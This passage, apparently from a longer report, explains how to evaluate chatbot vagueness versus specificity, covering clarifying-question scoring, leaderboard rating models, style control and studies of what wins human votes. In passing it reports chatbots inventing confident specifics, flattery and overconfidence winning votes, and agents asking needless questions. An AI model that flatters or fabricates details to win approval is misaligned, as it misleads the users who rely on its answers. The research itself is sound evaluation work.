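A clarifying question can be vague too. "Could you tell me more?" would suit almost any message, and the baker might repeat that the loaf is dense. *Clarify or Answer* (2026) has raters give a clarifying question 1 if its answer would settle the original question, ½ if it would resolve part of the ambiguity, and 0 if it would change nothing. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) calculate a similar score automatically by measuring how much the user's reply raises the log probability of the correct final answer, which is close to PMI. "How much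 flour are you using?" should score well because the amount of salt follows from the answer.

Systems can also ask too many questions. *LHAW* (2026) removed details from long tasks and let AI agents question a simulated user. Among trials with at least one question, a judge model found that GPT-5.2 asked needless questions in 38% and the Gemini models asked too few in 31%. An agent that asks about everything avoids wrong guesses but leaves most of the work to the user.

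### Labelling replies as warranted or unwarranted

An evaluator can combine these judgements in four labels:

| | Warranted | Unwarranted |
|---|---|---|
| **Specific** | "The dough probably needs a longer rise…" **Earns credit.** | "Your flour has only 9% protein," when the baker never said which flour it was. **Counts against the system.** |
| **General** | "How much flour are you using? About 2% of its weight is usual." **Does not count against it.** | "Bread texture depends on many factors…" **Counts against the system.** |

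A few rules settle most of the awkward cases. A reply that hedges and then invents something, as ChatGPT did with "PGGB", is specific and unwarranted. So is a lucky guess, such as answering "Apache" to a question about "this chief". Geronimo was Apache, but nothing in the question pointed to him. If the system states its assumption and then answers, the reply can be warranted. A request for a detail that the user has already given, or that wouldn't change the answer, is general and unwarranted.

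Raters will probably disagree most about whether a system should have asked for more information. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that physicians disagreed in 30.0% of cases about seeking context and 19.2% of cases about hedging. Missing information in the prompt multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5 but explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Real medical uncertainty made no difference to the odds. Raters may agree more often if an expert lists the details each prompt lacks, and marks which are essential, before anyone sees the replies.

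The set of prompts should include many that need a definite answer and many that don't. In this invented example, three bots each answer 100 of both kinds:

| | Specific, warranted | Specific, unwarranted | General, warranted | General, unwarranted | Share specific | Share that counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot D, which adapts | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 50% | 20% |
| Bot E, which always tries to be definite | 90 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 95% | 50% |
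| Bot F, which is always general | 0 | 0 | 60 | 140 | 0% | 70% |

Ranking by specificity puts bot E first, although half its replies are unwarranted. The evaluator should report the two kinds of unwarranted reply separately, because an invented drug dose can do far more harm than an empty remark about health. The mix of prompts matters as much. Suppose that 10 of bot E's unwarranted replies, and 20 of bot D's, came from prompts that needed a definite answer. A test with only those prompts would show half as many faults for bot E as for bot D, and would leave out bot E's 90 inventions on the other prompts.

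## Reading and correcting a ranking of chatbots

A leaderboard combines many votes on pairs of replies into one rating for each chatbot. Like a win rate, the rating doesn't show why a chatbot won, so a vague chatbot may rank well just because its opponents made mistakes. Some leaderboards adjust for length and formatting, but specificity needs different treatment because it is part of what makes a reply good.

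### How votes become ratings

Because win rates depend on the opponents, most leaderboards use the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that links a reward model's scores to people's choices. It gives each chatbot one rating and predicts every vote from the difference between two ratings. On the usual scale,

P(chatbot 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*R*₁ − *R*₂)/400)).

A computer searches for the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the time. If one chatbot leads a second by 100 points and the second leads a third by 100, the first should beat the third 76% of the time, even if nobody has ever compared them.

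Only the differences between ratings matter, so each organiser picks a reference point. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) sets Llama 4 Maverick's rating at 1000. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) sets the average rating at 1000 for votes from Compar:IA, a comparison site run by the French government. A rating of 1100 on one leaderboard therefore can't be compared with a rating of 1100 on another.

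Organisers also have to decide how to count ties. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same base model, then asked people to vote between the results. They counted a tie as half a win for each side, and treated a vote of "both are bad" the same way. Such votes made up 129 of the 1,291 accepted in the first round. A tie between two useless replies therefore affects the ratings in the same way as a tie between two excellent ones. Zilinskas and colleagues left ties out.

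The model assumes that one number is enough to predict how a chatbot will do against any opponent. A vague chatbot could easily break this assumption by beating chatbots whose answers are specific but often wrong, and losing to those whose answers are specific and rarely wrong. Its rating would then depend on which other chatbots were on the leaderboard.

### Adjusting for length and formatting

In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. Scale AI found that a reply won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other reply, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. A chatbot could therefore rise on a leaderboard by writing more.

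LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran Arena under its old name, Chatbot Arena, introduced a correction called style control. As Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain, the correction adds terms for style to the Bradley–Terry model. With length alone, the formula becomes

P(reply 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂ + *γz*))),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the chatbots' ratings before rescaling, *γ* is the strength of the voters' preference for longer replies, and

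*z* = (length₁ − length₂) / (length₁ + length₂).

Because *z* divides the difference in length by the total length, a difference of 20 tokens counts for more between short replies. For replies of 40 and 20 tokens, *z* is 0.33, but for replies of 520 and 500 it is only 0.02.

Suppose two chatbots are equally good, but one always writes 600 tokens and the other 200. Then *z* is 0.5. If *γ* is 0.8, the wordier chatbot wins about 60% of the time, so the plain model would rate it about 70 points higher. Adding the length term removes this lead. Fitting the model estimates *γ* and the ratings together from the same votes, which works only if the difference in length varies, for example because the wordier chatbot sometimes writes the shorter reply or because other pairs of chatbots differ less.

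Arena's version has four terms, one each for length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. When LMSYS introduced it, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Length had the largest effect of the four.

Li and colleagues cite a similar correction for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's replies to 805 prompts with reference replies. The corrected version, Length-Controlled AlpacaEval, fits a regression to GPT-4's choices and predicts what the win rate would have been if both replies had been equally long. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) shows why AlpacaEval needed this correction. The replies GPT-4 preferred averaged 325 words, and those it rejected averaged 239. In a set of human votes from Chatbot Arena, the averages were closer, at 192 and 160.

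Style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without it. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the search leaderboard went back to ranking without style control by default in August 2025, because style affected votes differently there. It also records that in May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. Voters in these chats favoured the reply on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a term for each bias.

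The adjustments can make a large difference. In the first round of Huang and colleagues' experiment, people's ratings put NVIDIA's own chatbot 21 points above the best one trained by an agent (1182 against 1161) before style control, but only one point above it (1095 against 1094) after. On Compar:IA, adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. But Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that the adjusted rankings agreed better with outside tests of ability, and they recommend publishing the adjusted and unadjusted rankings side by side.

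### Why the same adjustment fails for specificity

An adjusted rating estimates which chatbot would win if the two replies were alike in some respect. How useful this is depends on the feature being adjusted for. Appearing on the left doesn't make a reply better, so adjusting for position loses no information about quality. The case for adjusting for formatting is nearly as clear, because bold type can make a reply easier to read but doesn't give the user any new information. When Zhang and colleagues removed formatting such as bold type from replies and left the rest unchanged, GPT-4 Turbo favoured the version with bold 89.5% of the time.

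Whether to adjust for length is less clear, because a longer reply may also be more complete. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate the two, and Zilinskas and colleagues warn that adjusting for length can remove real information about quality. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, for example, one chatbot's median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens after its agent trained it further on people's votes. Even with style control, the chatbot went from 207 points behind NVIDIA's chatbot to 35 behind. Some of that gain probably came from more useful content, which a reader of the ranking would want to count.

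Treating specificity as a nuisance makes even less sense. Removing the bold type from the advice about a longer rise would leave the advice intact, but removing the rising time and the temperature would leave almost nothing. Suppose two chatbots write equally well and make equally few errors, but one wins 70% of the time because it is more specific. A ranking with a term for specificity would rate the two as equal, because it estimates which would win if both were equally vague. The baker wants to know which chatbot is more likely to help with the bread.

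A single term for specificity would also combine two effects that need to be measured separately. Voters may reward definite claims that are right and punish those that are wrong, and the mix of the two will change with the difficulty of the prompts.

### Splitting the comparisons by type

A better method is to sort the comparisons by what each reply did and calculate a win rate for each group. In an invented example, bot A is often vague and bot B is always specific. Both answer the same 1,000 prompts, and one voter judges each pair of replies. A wins 57.5% of the time, which would put it about 53 points ahead on the Elo scale.

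| What the replies were like | Comparisons | A's wins | A's win rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vague, B specific and right | 500 | 225 | 45% | ±4 points |
| A vague, B specific but wrong | 300 | 270 | 90% | ±3 points |
| Both specific and right | 200 | 80 | 40% | ±7 points |
| All | 1,000 | 575 | 57.5% | ±3 points |

A's lead comes entirely from B's errors. In the other 700 comparisons, A won 305 times, or 44%. Voters slightly preferred B's specific answers when those answers were right.

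A regression with a term for specificity would overstate how much these voters prefer vagueness. When both replies were specific, A won 40% of the time. When A was vague and B was specific, A won 495 of 800 comparisons, or 62%. In the regression, being vague would appear to multiply a reply's odds of winning by about 2.4. Most of that increase comes from voters rejecting B's errors. Without the 300 comparisons where B made errors, the figure falls to about 1.2, which could easily be due to chance.

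The split also lets readers adapt the result to their own questions. B was wrong on 30% of these prompts. If the win rates within each kind of comparison stayed the same, the two bots would tie if B were wrong on about 14%. For someone with easier questions, where B is wrong only 5% of the time, A would win about 46% of comparisons and B would rank higher. This is a rough guide, because easier questions might also change how often voters prefer a correct, specific answer.

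The result also depends on whether voters notice the errors. If they missed half of B's errors and voted in those cases as if B had been right, A's overall win rate would fall to about 51%, although neither bot had changed. Someone who can check the facts should therefore sort the replies without seeing the votes.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) gives a reason to keep voting and fact-checking separate. Crowdworkers in the study were more likely to mark a reply as factually wrong if a chatbot had written it for a different prompt, even though they were told to judge whether its claims were true regardless of the request. They had probably formed a low opinion of the whole reply. Someone who has just voted against a reply may likewise be too ready to find an error in it.

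Real comparisons have more groups than this example. A may be wrong too, both replies may be vague, or a general reply may be warranted. An evaluator can apply the four labels from the previous section to each reply, then report every combination with enough comparisons to be informative. A group of 20 comparisons has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, so the evaluator may need to combine the rarest combinations into one row.

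Existing ways of splitting a ranking mostly don't separate vague replies from wrong ones. Arena (2026), for example, lets readers filter its rankings by the kind of prompt, such as expert questions or those from a particular profession. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) come closer in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*. They had GPT-4o suggest why the voter chose the winner in each of 18,319 Chatbot Arena votes, reduced the suggestions to 21 common reasons and made a separate ranking for each. GPT-4 was the best model overall but only third for conciseness, where GPT-3.5 came first. PaLM 2 was sixth overall and fourteenth for conciseness.

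GPT-4o listed clarity as a reason for 48% of these votes, thoroughness for 39% and accuracy for 29%. But these are guesses made after the fact, and a voter may have chosen a reply because it seemed thorough when it only listed many topics. Sorting by what the replies contain avoids guessing voters' reasons.

### When errors are a good reason to prefer the vague bot

A's lead may still be a good reason to choose A, if errors are costly enough. Suppose a correct, specific answer is worth 1 point to the user, a vague answer is worth nothing and an error costs *L* points. The 200 comparisons in which both bots were right cancel out. On the other 800 prompts, B earns

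500 − 300*L*,

while A earns nothing. B is therefore the better choice as long as *L* is below about 1.7.

For baking advice, a wrong answer might do half as much harm as a right answer does good, because the baker can try again with the next loaf. B then scores 350 points and is clearly the better choice, even though it lost the vote. For drug doses, a wrong answer might do ten times as much harm as a right answer does good. B then scores −2,500 points, and a user who had to rely on one of the bots without checking its answers should choose A.

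Voters may partly account for these consequences, but a vote against a slightly wrong oven temperature affects the ranking as much as a vote against a dangerous dose. The consequences of an error also depend on whether the user can catch it in time. A programmer who runs faulty code will often see at once that it doesn't work, while a patient may not discover a wrong dose until it has done harm.

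A vague answer can also do harm. If someone describes stroke symptoms, replying that headaches have many causes could delay treatment. The points for A should then also be negative, and B could be the safer choice despite its errors.

It also matters whether A's vague replies to the 300 prompts that B got wrong were warranted or merely avoided the question. Ideally, a chatbot would answer like B when B is right and admit that it doesn't know on the other 300. With the same scoring, it would earn 500 points whatever the penalty for errors. An evaluator who sees only that A won 57.5% of the votes has no reason to look for such a chatbot.

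### What drives people's votes

Several recent studies have looked for the features that make people prefer a reply. None tested vagueness directly, but they help in judging whether it might have shaped a real ranking.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. In each conversation, up to four models replied to a person's first message, and the person rated each reply from 1 to 100. The paper compares 29,347 replies from 21 models, controlling for the prompt, the model and the order in which the replies appeared. The table shows the difference in rating points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature, with the others held constant.

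| Feature of the reply | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Caution markers | +0.05 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | −2.14 |

The relevance score measures how similar the reply and the prompt are in meaning, so the remark about bread texture would probably score well. Length may partly reflect content, since half of the replies had 57 words or fewer and a longer one could say much more. When people chose between two replies from the same model later in a conversation, the figure for length was lower but still positive, at 1.84 points.

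Caution markers are phrases that warn or hedge. Their figure of 0.05 is well within the margin of error, so the study found no sign that people reward or punish such phrases in themselves. But a vague reply may contain no hedges, as in "Exercise supports health", and a reply that hedges may still make several definite claims.

The study's closest measure to specificity is "informational density", which counts numbers and capitalised words. It would count "96 °C" and "Roger Federer", but also a heading such as "Data Utilization". The measure had almost no connection with how factual and informative people thought a reply was, but people thought longer replies were more factual and informative. They may have taken length as a sign of information, though longer replies may also have contained more of it.

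Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers more recent chatbots. People in the UK and US talked to two models at a time about subjects of their choice, then voted between them. By June 2026, they had cast 50,769 votes with a clear winner, across 51 models. A language model then scored the conversations for various features. Prolific reports the effect of each feature as an odds ratio, the factor by which a reply's odds of winning rise when it has one standard deviation more of the feature than its rival. These ratios account for each model's overall strength.

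| Feature of the conversation | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Engagement with the user | 1.31 |
| Achieving the user's goal | 1.28 |
| Grounding in the user's situation | 1.21 |
| Flattery and excessive agreement | 1.12 |
| Length | 0.96 |
| Confidence that matches the evidence | 0.91 |

People tended to favour chatbots that dealt with their own situation, even when both chatbots did equally well at achieving the user's goal. The odds ratio was 1.21, which would turn an even contest into a 55% chance of winning. This is evidence against a general taste for generic replies. But well-calibrated answers lost slightly more often than overconfident ones, so an honest "I can't give an exact time" might lose to an invented figure.

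Length slightly reduced the chance of winning, unlike in PRISM and in Huang and colleagues' experiment. The newer models' replies may already be long enough that extra words add little, whereas some chatbots in the other two studies gave very short answers. A correction for length from one leaderboard may therefore not suit another.

Prolific suggests that close votes may depend on things its measures missed, such as whether a chatbot committed to a recommendation instead of hedging, but its own test did not support this. A language model proposed features that might explain people's choices, including "commits to a recommendation". When Prolific had the conversations scored for these features without showing who had won, its predictions became 1.4 percentage points less accurate. Its best predictions of individual votes are right only about 66% of the time.

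Prolific also made an adjusted ranking that removes the effects of nuisances such as flattery, length and unfounded confidence but keeps the credit for achieving the user's goal, which is part of quality. The adjusted ranking correlated at 0.99 with the original, but some models moved. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, fell from fifth to tenth. The language model that scored the conversations could have wrongly scored a broad overview as a useful answer, and the adjustment would not correct that.

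To study what a single overall score leaves out, Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers mark which of ten kinds of error a reply contained and another group rate its overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score the most, while factual errors and misstatements of what was in the request lowered it much less. A chatbot that answers readily and is sometimes wrong may therefore get a better overall score than one that declines when unsure.

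In another experiment, the researchers told models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or with authority. The cautious replies got the worst ratings. They were less likely than ordinary replies to contain factual errors, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers thought they contained more. The workers also missed more errors in the authoritative replies.

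This limits the argument that vague replies win because nobody can find a mistake in them. A reply that makes few claims may avoid errors and still look wrong if it sounds unsure. But a vague reply can also sound confident, as in "Exercise improves body composition and enhances well-being." Such a reply might avoid the penalties for both errors and sounding unsure. The experiment didn't compare confident, vague replies with specific ones.

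None of these studies measured vagueness, so they can't show how many votes replies gain or lose by being vague. Their closest measure of whether a reply is generic is its grounding in the user's situation, and informational density is a rough measure of whether it contains little information. Counterfactual pairs, like those made by Bharadwaj and colleagues, give more direct evidence.

### What a published comparison should report

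Readers can only judge whether vagueness affected a ranking if the publisher provides enough detail. A good report would include the following:

1. **The judges and their question.** Give the exact wording, and state whether the judges were users, crowdworkers, experts or a language model. Explain whether they could check the answers. For an LLM judge, include how often it chose the vague version in counterfactual pairs and how often people did.

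2. **The prompts.** Describe where they came from, how hard they were and what share needed a definite answer.

3. **The votes.** Give the number for each pair of chatbots, the margin of error, and separate counts for ties and "both are bad". Two chatbots can tie often because both are good or because neither is any use.

4. **Ratings with and without adjustment.** List the features behind the adjustment and the estimated effect of each. Specificity and accuracy should not be among them.

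5. **Error rates.** Have people who know the subject check the replies without seeing the votes. Report serious errors separately from minor ones.

6. **Specificity.** Report it alongside sensibleness, since GenericBot came out ahead of a working chatbot on sensibleness alone. State what share of the general replies was warranted.

7. **Results by type of comparison.** Show the win rate and the number of comparisons for each group, such as those in which one reply was vague and the other was specific and right.

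8. **A context swap.** Give the acceptance rates for replies under their own prompts, under unrelated prompts and under other prompts on the same topic.

9. **Unpublished results.** *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises Arena for letting companies test models privately and publish selected scores. If a company tests ten equally good versions, each with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. The report should say how many versions each company tested.

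10. **Removed models.** The same paper found that many models had disappeared from Arena's leaderboard without notice, which can make the remaining ratings less reliable. Scale AI promises a public list of removed models and 30 days' warning before each removal.

11. **Examples.** Publish a random sample of prompts with both replies and the votes, including some from each type of comparison. Readers can then check for themselves whether the replies labelled vague really are.
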